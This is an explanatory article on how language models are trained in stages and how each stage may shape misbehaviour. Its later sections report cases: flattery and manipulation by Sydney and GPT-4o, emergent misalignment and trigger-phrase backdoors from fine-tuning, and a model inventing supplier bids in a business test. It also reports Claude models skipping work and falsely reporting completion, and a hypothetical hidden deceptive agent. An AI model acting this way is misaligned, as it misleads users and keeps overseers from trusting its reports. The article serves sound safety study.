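# Training language models in stages, from imitating text to rewarding outcomes, and the risk of rewarding money and power

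## How language models are trained in stages

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such programs. Developers train one by starting with billions of more or less random numbers and adjusting them over weeks or months until the program's output scores well on some measure. The measures have changed over the years. In the first stage, developers score the model on how well it predicts existing text, mostly written by people. In a later stage, they score it on whether people like its answers. Since 2024, a growing part of training has scored it on whether its work passes automated checks, such as software tests. AI safety researchers care about these differences because what a model is scored on seems to shape how it behaves after training, including how it misbehaves.

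### Tokens, weights and loss

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a list of 250,624 tokens. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token on its list. The software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It then runs the model again on the longer text, and can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps.

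A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it uses to turn text into probabilities. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights but uses only about 24 billion of them for any one token. Training a model means changing its weights, which hold everything it has learned.

To change the weights in a useful direction, developers need a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For text prediction, the loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch of text.

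### Copying examples and learning by trial and error

Prediction of this kind is imitation and needs examples to copy, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts. In the terms of reinforcement learning, which are older than language models, the model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible output in each situation. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the final score. It may be a single answer to a sum, or a long session in which the model opens files, runs commands and reads the results. The environment consists of the task, the tools and the scoring program. The reward is the score, and the training program changes the weights to make outputs with a high reward more likely. A reward is only a number used to update the weights, and whether training on it leaves a model with aims of its own is a separate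 question.

A model can learn to multiply 17 by 24 through imitation or reinforcement learning. For imitation, developers supply a worked solution, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens in turn. This pushes the model towards that solution's method, even if the model would have reached 408 another way. For reinforcement learning, developers need to supply only the answer, 408. If the model makes eight attempts and three end in 408, training makes everything in those three more likely and everything in the other five less likely. The advantage is that nobody has to supply a good method. But one of the three successes may have come from a lucky guess or a shortcut, and training makes that more likely too.

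In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) similarly explains that fine-tuning on examples updates the model per token, while reinforcement learning from feedback works on the whole response and also provides information about what to avoid.

Trial and error teaches a model nothing when all eight attempts at a problem fail, because there is nothing to strengthen, or when all eight succeed, because there is nothing to choose between. *Rufus-Air*, a paper from Amazon by Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes a recipe that therefore dropped problems the model already solved and, at most stages, problems it never solved. Imitation comes first for the same reason, since a model that starts from random numbers would never stumble on a correct proof.

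### The order of events, 2018 to 2026

Pretraining is the first stage and usually takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict each next token in web pages, books, code and scientific papers. According to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), models usually train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, chosen from a pool ten to twenty times larger. OpenAI developed GPT-1 (2018), GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) when training consisted almost entirely of pretraining.

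Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert gives the example of prompting two models with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and eventually the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3, an open model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

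Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect examples of good answers and train the model on them with the same loss as before, so the model is still learning to imitate text, but from a narrower and better-chosen set. These sets have grown from about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to about a million for Tülu 3 two years later, by Lambert's count. Chang and colleagues used nine million.

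InstructGPT also set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers had used human comparisons to train programs on Atari games in 2017, and on language models in 2019. The InstructGPT recipe had three steps:

1. SFT on demonstrations gave the model the form of an assistant.
2. People compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to give the preferred answer the higher score.
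3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and hinted that it had used the same recipe. Two variants have become common since. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judge with another AI model. Lambert notes that much of what is still called human feedback now comes from models.

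The score used in training changed again in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's plots showed that performance rose by about the same amount each time the computing power used for reinforcement learning doubled. The Tülu 3 paper named the underlying method that year as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, made it popular in 2025. RLVR is the main form of outcome-based training, which scores the result of an episode regardless of how the model reached it. According to Lambert, developers now use far more computing power on every stage than they did in 2022, and a growing share of it goes to RLVR.

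Real training recipes are messier than a single pass through pretraining, SFT, RLHF and RLVR. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, the recipe for DeepSeek-R1 used a small round of SFT, then reinforcement learning, then a new round of SFT on the best outputs of the model so far, then reinforcement learning again.

By 2026, developers had established another stage between pretraining and the later stages, called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes midtraining on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents, mostly whole software projects and their histories, with a small share of transcripts in which AI agents use tools. In an early experiment, midtraining raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by 3.8 points with those transcripts and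 by less than one point without them. A model may therefore now learn by imitation to act as well as write before reinforcement learning begins.

Two fully described recipes from 2026 differ in what they do next. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions it could not answer. They merged the weights of the five copies into one model, which took minutes, then looked for remaining gaps and closed them with SFT. This final imitation stage took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for reinforcement learning.

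The Amazon recipe has eight steps. It starts with SFT, then applies reinforcement learning in turn to reasoning, coding, instruction-following, general tool use, coding as an agent and web search, and ends with RLHF. Chang and colleagues chose this order mainly by how easily a model could game each reward. Exact checks on mathematics and code come early, and the preference judge comes last, so that the model spends the least time optimizing the most gameable reward. Every later step changes the same weights and can undo earlier gains. Their model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 67.8% after the coding-agent step to 65.6% at the end.

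Most of what outsiders know in this much detail comes from open models, because the leading companies publish little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but its account of the training process describes everything after pretraining in one sentence, as aimed at producing an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's published constitution. The card also mentions workers who select preferred answers, and a later chapter reviews reward hacking (high scores won in ways the designers did not intend) in reinforcement-learning environments. A reader can infer that Anthropic uses both kinds of training, but not in what order or proportion. Chang and colleagues complain that even for open models, most recipes are "reported thinly".

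### A failure for each kind of score

In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed that each kind of score produces its own recognisable form of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend). The labels in quotation marks are his.

| Stage | What the stage scores | Who or what does the scoring | Failure Byrnes associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and SFT | How well the model predicts the next token | No judge; the training text is the standard | "Seven deadly sins": the vices of the people in the text, such as pride, jealousy and spite |
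| RLHF and DPO | Which of two answers is better | People | "Glazing": flattery, and telling people what they want to hear |
| RLVR | Whether the result passes a check | A program | "Literal genie": passing the check by any means that works, however ruthless |
| RLAIF | Whether the answer meets written criteria | Another language model | "Trickster": lies and tricks where the judge is easy to fool |

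The reasoning behind the last two rows is that a program checks exactly what its author wrote, whereas a language model can roughly follow what the author meant. An AI judge would catch most genie-like behaviour, but it would miss deception on tasks too hard for it to evaluate, and a model trained against it would learn which tasks those are. Byrnes adds, as a rule of thumb, that the more developers rely on one kind of score, the more they get the kind of failure associated with it.

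He cautions that the failures mix because laboratories mix the stages. A single model may act like a genie in situations that resemble an automatic test and like a trickster in those that resemble a judged one. The line between human and AI judges is thin, and he accepts that one could merge those rows. He describes behaviour and leaves open what motives, if any, lie behind it. He also says that he relies more on reports than on heavy use of the models, and that the alignment of language models is not his main field.

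The training recipes of 2026 complicate the first row of the table. Byrnes himself points out that SFT on the transcripts of a ruthless model can produce another ruthless model, although the training is formally imitation. This could happen in practice, since other models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote many of the examples that Chang and colleagues used for SFT. A fault that appears after imitation training may therefore have started in another model's reinforcement learning. The table should probably be read as a set of hypotheses about where a behaviour comes from, and testing them requires copies of a model saved during training. The K2 Team released 380 such copies, from every stage of their six models, but the leading companies do not usually offer outsiders anything comparable.

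### Money, power and victory as scores

The reward in this kind of training can be any number that a program can compute, not only a score from an answer key or software test. It could be a bank balance, a market share or the result of a contest against another company's model. Developers already measure some of these. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 set a record for running a simulated vending-machine business, and along the way it made up bids from suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds. The test did not change the model's weights, but training on the same score would.

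A later stage of training could score models on the money they earned, the power they gained or the rivals they beat. Neither of the two full recipes above has a stage that rewards profit or power, so any account of the effects is partly a forecast. It can also draw on training that developers have already tried. Game-playing programs have learned for decades from wins and losses against copies of themselves, and Claude models have had some training on business tasks.

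## Imitation: predicting what a human would write

The next-token loss, which pretraining and SFT share, is the average of −ln p over all N tokens of the training text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, the same as a blind guess among four equally likely tokens.

A model scores best on this loss by matching how often people write each continuation. Suppose that in some context 70% of writers continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". A model that predicts 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. If it put 0.95 on "yes", its average loss would rise to 0.93, because the loss on each "no" would be much higher. The same holds when the continuations are false or unkind, so if three in ten replies to a certain kind of forum post are insults, an ideal predictor puts 30% of its probability on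 insults.

### From prediction to action

A model's prediction of what a person would do becomes an action when a person or program carries it out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can predict a grandmaster's chess moves. The model can also play chess if software makes whichever move it predicts. Similarly, a model that predicts how a support worker would answer an email does the support worker's job once someone connects it to software that sends the predicted replies.

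A base model turns observations directly into behaviour, which Steven Byrnes calls "magical transmutation" in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). For people, whether they act on what they observe also depends on what they want. In his example, someone who watches a skateboarder learns to expect certain movements, but takes up skateboarding only if they want to, and may avoid it if they despise the skateboarder.

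Imitation training also makes it hard to say who is acting. In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that language models fit none of the designs that earlier AI safety researchers had debated, such as the oracle, a system that only answers questions. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, janus saw GPT as a simulator, which can produce text by many different characters without being any of them. For example, it continues a physics lecture as a lecturer and a ransom note as a kidnapper. Murray Shanahan and colleagues added in 2023 that the model usually simulates a weighted mixture of all the characters who could have written the text so far, and that each new sentence narrows this mixture.

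### Consequence-blindness

The text used in pretraining is already written, so the model's predictions don't change which token comes next. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls such training consequence-blind because the loss never depends on what a prediction causes.

A story might turn into a wedding, which is easy to predict, or a murder investigation, which is hard. A model that could influence the plot could lower its later losses by steering the story toward the wedding. Training never encourages this, because the chapter continues as written whatever the model predicts, and wrongly predicting a wedding only increases the loss.

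The model may still look ahead. Predicting a strong chess move can require working out the opponent's replies, and the essay cites evidence that models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as the name appears, before those facts are needed to predict a token.

Consequence-blindness should limit power-seeking because money, computing power and protection from shutdown are mostly useful for what they make possible later. Training that never scores later effects cannot favour a model for gaining these advantages, or for behaving well now in order to do something else once nobody is checking.

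Much of the training text comes from people who plan, bargain and deceive. For example, the owner of a flat might invent a rival offer in an email exchange with a buyer. To predict the owner's next message well, a model needs some representation of what the owner wants, what the buyer believes and which lie would work. If someone then uses the model to write to a real buyer, it may produce the lie, and the buyer may pay more. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* accepts this but argues that the model would be seeking power for the simulated character, not for itself.

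That distinction affects how far the behaviour is likely to go. On this account, a model should scheme about as often as people do in similar text, and text about negotiating over a flat rarely includes an attempt to take over a data centre. Byrnes argues that a model that imitates kind people should also stay kind when circumstances change, because the people in internet text mostly do. He cautions that much of the text is fiction, and that a model may generalize from it in ways no person would.

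A deeper objection is that a model trained with a consequence-blind loss may not be consequence-blind itself. *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* imagines that training finds a program containing an agent, Azazel, with aims of his own. Azazel predicts text as well as he can so that training will keep the program, and waits. The loss would not distinguish this program from an honest predictor. Jeremy Gillen once told audiences that simulators were safe and that only reinforcement learning made language models dangerous, but he now thinks he was wrong. The thought experiment shows that a low loss does not guarantee an honest predictor, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to find a program like Azazel's. The misbehaviour that people have actually seen after imitation training has looked much more like the flat owner's than like Azazel's.

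### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine Bing. Fortune (2023) reported that during a two-hour conversation, Sydney told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose "I'm in love with you" and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Another Fortune (2023) article describes an earlier exchange, from November 2022, in which Sydney turned rude after a user named Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia.

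Byrnes uses Sydney, Bing's chatbot, as a main example of misalignment from imitation and says it was trained without any reinforcement learning. Many people first assumed the opposite. For example, an early 2023 commentary in Communications of the ACM was written on the assumption that Sydney was more or less ChatGPT with a bigger model, RLHF included, and presented it as a puzzle that Sydney went wrong so much faster than ChatGPT.

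The evidence leans towards Byrnes. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) says that the company began testing GPT-4 in late summer 2022. OpenAI spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 with human feedback before releasing it in March 2023, so an early copy would have missed most of that work. Microsoft's document describes its safeguards at length, including answers based on search results, filters for harmful content, written instructions to the model and a cap on the length of chats, but never mentions reinforcement learning. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story covered in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the early model gave "inaccurate or bizarre" responses.

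But a company may use a method without mentioning it. On 1 March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who led Bing, wrote on Twitter that the chatbot's new modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". So the chatbot was using RLHF within weeks of its launch. The first version, in February, probably had little or none, but the public record doesn't establish that it had none at all.

Parakhin's explanation of the outbursts fits imitation well. He wrote that in long chats the model lost track of who had said what and continued the pattern, and if someone is arguing, the most likely continuation is more argument. Microsoft's quick fix was to limit the number of turns.

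Imitation explains how Sydney misbehaved better than how much, since other chatbots of the time had learned from similar text and were much calmer. Sydney may have misbehaved more partly because Microsoft gave it a personality on purpose. According to the programme notes for an April 2026 interview with Parakhin on the podcast Latent Space, that personality "was not an accident". If so, the jealousy and spite came from human writing, and Microsoft's choices may have made Sydney more likely to imitate them.

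Sydney could also search the web, and it soon found articles about its own behaviour. Those articles could then be used to train later models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of such text by adding synthetic documents about AI to the pretraining data. Extra documents about misaligned AI made models misbehave noticeably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. The finding suggests that changing the text is a fairly direct remedy for faults of imitation. It also weakens the case for consequence-blindness, because a model that learns from text about AI, or by AI, no longer learns from a record independent of what models do.

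### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

A small amount of SFT can also change which character a model plays. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The examples did not discuss ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave bored users dangerous advice.

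In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the insecure code was equally bad with or without that request, the broader misbehaviour seems to have come from what the code implied about its author. A person who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, and a model that has learned from human writing can make that connection. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with that phrase.

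Later work supports this reading. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports, even in models with only half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity inside affected models that, in ordinary text, was strongest on passages by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made an unaffected model misbehave, and weakening it made an affected model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. An account of the original work published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported a higher peak rate of misaligned answers, about 50%, in a newer and more capable model.

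None of this required reinforcement learning, although researchers have since seen misbehaviour spread in a similar way from reward hacking. The 20% rate comes from questions chosen because they drew out the effect, and the rate was much lower on a wider set.

### The difficulty of exceeding the people imitated

An ideal predictor of human text writes what people would write, which may be false or may not work. The essay *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* describes an expensive experiment that nobody has run. If asked for the results, a model may produce what a person would have made up, and nothing in its training would correct it.

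A model can predict experts well and still perform worse than they do. Douglas and colleagues describe a trader who buys or sells on private information and always makes a profit. A model that sees the trades but not the information learns that a profit follows every trade. When it trades for itself, it has no private information, so it chooses at random whether to buy or sell but still predicts a profit each time. Language models make the same mistake when they guess that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper and then treat the guess as evidence that he did.

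The second example is a game in which a player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. One in eight plays three diamonds and wins. Half begin with a heart, and half of those win, so a quarter of all players win after opening with a heart. Two thirds of the winners therefore began with a heart. When prompted to continue the record of a winning game, the model will also open with a heart two times in three. If it opens with a diamond, it will choose two more and win for certain. Overall, it wins two thirds of its games, although it could win all of them by always choosing three diamonds.

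Developers could improve the model's play by retraining it on its own winning games, but not by adding more data from the same players. With repeated retraining, the chance that it opens with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best possible play. It also ends consequence-blindness, because the model now learns from games that its own choices produced, selected by whether it won.

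A model trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games between players rated 1,000 or below, and it played at about 1,500 when the software always took its most likely move. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than any one player's choice, but choosing it does not produce moves that none of the players would have found. The gain disappeared when the training games included players rated up to 1,500.

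### Distillation: imitating another model

Developers can get past the human ceiling more cheaply through distillation, which means imitating a stronger model. The stronger model, called the teacher, writes answers or whole transcripts, and SFT trains another model, the student, to predict them. Distillation is now an ordinary part of training, as the Amazon recipe shows.

Like any other imitation, training a student model on a teacher model's transcripts does not reward the student for the consequences of what it writes. But the teacher's own training may have rewarded outcomes, so a student that imitates a ruthless teacher can become ruthless too. The argument that imitation limits power-seeking assumes that humans wrote the text, so it applies to a student only to the extent that its teacher behaves like a human.

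A student model may pick up its teacher's bad behaviour even if developers delete the transcripts in which the teacher visibly cheats. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the underlying model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. A teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code also passed on misaligned behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different base models, so the danger is greatest when a company trains a new model on the output of a closely related one.

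## Approval: rewarding the answers that judges prefer

A model that imitates text well repeats people's mistakes about as often as people make them. Approval training instead has judges compare the model's answers, then makes the kind they prefer more common. Because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, the model can end up writing better answers than its judges would. It also learns to do anything else judges like, such as telling them they are right.

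### Turning comparisons into a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors agreed on which of two answers was better only about 73% of the time.

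To turn these comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that only the difference between two scores affects which answer a judge will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. Each answer has a single score across all judges, so the formula cannot distinguish mild agreement from sharp division. Suppose 60% of judges love a joke and 40% hate it. It gets a lead of 0.4, the same as a joke that every judge finds slightly better than the alternative and picks 60% of the time.

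The reward model learns to estimate these scores. It is a language model whose last layer has been changed to produce one number for a whole answer instead of a probability for each token. Its loss on a pair of answers is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's choice. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores it 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings they had left out of the training. The models predicted those contractors' choices about 70% of the time, almost as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

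### Optimization and the penalty for drift

In the last step, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. It is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the policy now writes. Developers choose β, which sets how heavily drift is penalized. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". Developers need the penalty because the reward model learned from answers similar to those of the starting model, and its scores become unreliable for very different text.

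The best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a user's question, an honest one with a reward of 1 and a flattering one with a reward of 2.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Final share of flattery |
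|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Weak optimization, β = 2 | 0.6 × exp(0.5) = 0.99 | 0.4 × exp(1) = 1.09 | 52% |
| Strong optimization, β = 0.5 | 0.6 × exp(2) = 4.43 | 0.4 × exp(4) = 21.84 | 83% |

With β = 0.5, a model that always flattered would get a reward of 2 minus a drift penalty of 0.46, for a total of 1.54. A model that flattered 83% of the time would get an average reward of 1.83 minus a penalty of 0.20, for a higher total of 1.63.

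A reward lead of 1 means that judges prefer the flattering answer 73% of the time, so at β = 0.5 the model flatters more often than the judges choose flattery. If judges preferred flattery by only 55 to 45, its lead would be 0.2, and with β = 0.05 the model would still go from 40% flattery to 97%. Strong optimization can therefore make a model almost always give the kind of answer that judges only slightly prefer. The result also depends on how often the model flattered at first. With the original rewards of 1 and 2 and β = 0.5, a model that started at 1% would reach about 7%.

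Unlike imitation training, approval training rewards the model according to the consequences of what it writes. In the InstructGPT recipe, the only consequence that affects the reward is the score of a single answer. Training therefore rewards anything that sways the judge, but not gaining money or influence that would help the model later.

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula for π* to recover the reward from the policy. Up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. In the example with β = 0.5, the two final probabilities give a reward difference of 1. Developers can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the reward model's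 loss and train directly on the compared pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with the largest changes where the model had the order most wrong. DPO takes less computation because the model does not have to write new answers during training, but the judges therefore never see how its answers have changed.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Four days later, the company began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as complimenting users, the model fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

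The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The problem got past OpenAI's checks partly because one of them also measured approval. The company gave the update to a small number of users, and they liked it. But user approval had become part of the reward, and a model that has learned to please users will usually pass a test of whether they like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it relied on the good results.

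OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Several things changed at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs reward contributed.

### Where sycophancy comes from

People seem to prefer agreement, but only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta paper, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three large collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from rival models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, and agreement in those cases isn't sycophancy.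 But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment judges leaned slightly the other way.

Reward models learn to favor agreement with the user on some questions but not on others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies, which is a stronger form of optimization, made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement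 had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest.

Measurements taken during training are similarly mixed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, siding with the user's opinions, and validating people who ask for personal advice. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after SFT. Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions 72% of the time as a base model, 85% after SFT and 92% after DPO.

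This is fairly strong evidence that approval training is not solely to blame, contrary to what the table of failures by training stage might suggest. But the three models are small, with three to eight billion weights, and all were trained with DPO or a variant of it rather than the older method, in which a reward model scores newly generated answers. Frontier models that had gone through approval training also wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, so some of the sycophancy that appeared after SFT may have come from their approval training and spread through distillation.

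Part of the disagreement arises because people use "sycophancy" for two different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even base models moved towards an answer if the prompt included a remark such as "I think the answer is B", and they moved further if the remark came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. They seem to have learned this from human text, where a professor's opinion is usually good evidence.

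When the user merely objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, but models with further training often gave them up, including some they had held firmly. This tendency was already present after SFT. DPO then weakened it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2, another open model, it grew at every stage.

The two papers seem to disagree about base models, which Yang and colleagues found often gave in under pressure. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used a series of objections that later included justifications and citations, whereas the simple objection in the other experiment gave no reason. When Yao and colleagues had the user name a different answer, the base version of Llama 3.1 switched about half the time.

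Their work also shows that a low rate of changed answers doesn't necessarily mean users' remarks have little influence on a model. A model changes its answer only if the remark shifts its preference by more than the original answer's lead. Later training made these leads two to twenty times larger, so the models changed their answers less often after a single remark, even though the remark shifted their preferences about as much as before. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

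Some sycophancy appears without any further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, 14 models wrongly agreed 7 percentage points more often on average. A company that adds memory to its chatbot may therefore bring back some of the flattery it had trained away.

### When the judge is another model

RLAIF can use the same preference model, reward model and drift penalty, with a language model making the comparisons. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe a version from Anthropic:

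1. A person or model writes questions that test for some trait, such as a desire for power.
2. A language model writes two answers to each question.
3. A second model reads both answers and a written principle, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
4. A reward model learns from these probabilities.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a language model on the reward model's scores.

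Using a model as the judge instead of people makes comparisons much cheaper, and developers can change what they reward by rewriting a sentence in its instructions. They can also have the model play a role, such as a customer deciding whether to buy. But its mistakes are more regular. Forty contractors make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while a single model may make the same mistake every time it judges a similar answer. Training will then reinforce any behavior that exploits that mistake.

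Shapira and colleagues suggest that AI feedback could avoid the biases of human judges, but this depends on the AI judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They trained copies of a small model with judges told either to stress these values or to play them down. The copies whose judges stressed the values wrongly agreed about 3 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows that well-meant instructions can produce flattery, but not that AI judges generally do.

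A more serious worry is that models learn to look successful when the judge can't tell whether they have succeeded. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described months of difficult work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped the harder parts of a large task and reported that they had finished. Once, when he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it left out substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. When he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it had not.

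AI reviewers caught some of the cheating but were surprisingly easy to fool. Misleading reports occasionally convinced even reviewers that Greenblatt had told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Some runs that cheated got better reviews while achieving less. If these reviewers had provided the reward, training would have favoured the cheating.

Greenblatt thinks something like this did happen, and that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks is the main cause. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that worked in training rather than from a single aim. His observations are better evidence for the behavior than for its cause. Anthropic does not publish how it graded such tasks, and a penalty for long answers could also teach a model to stop early. Some of the failures may also reflect a lack of ability, since he used the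 models in an unusual way, on very hard tasks with little supervision. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable work, but expected it to persist where even experts disagree about what counts as success.

### The "good for humanity" experiment

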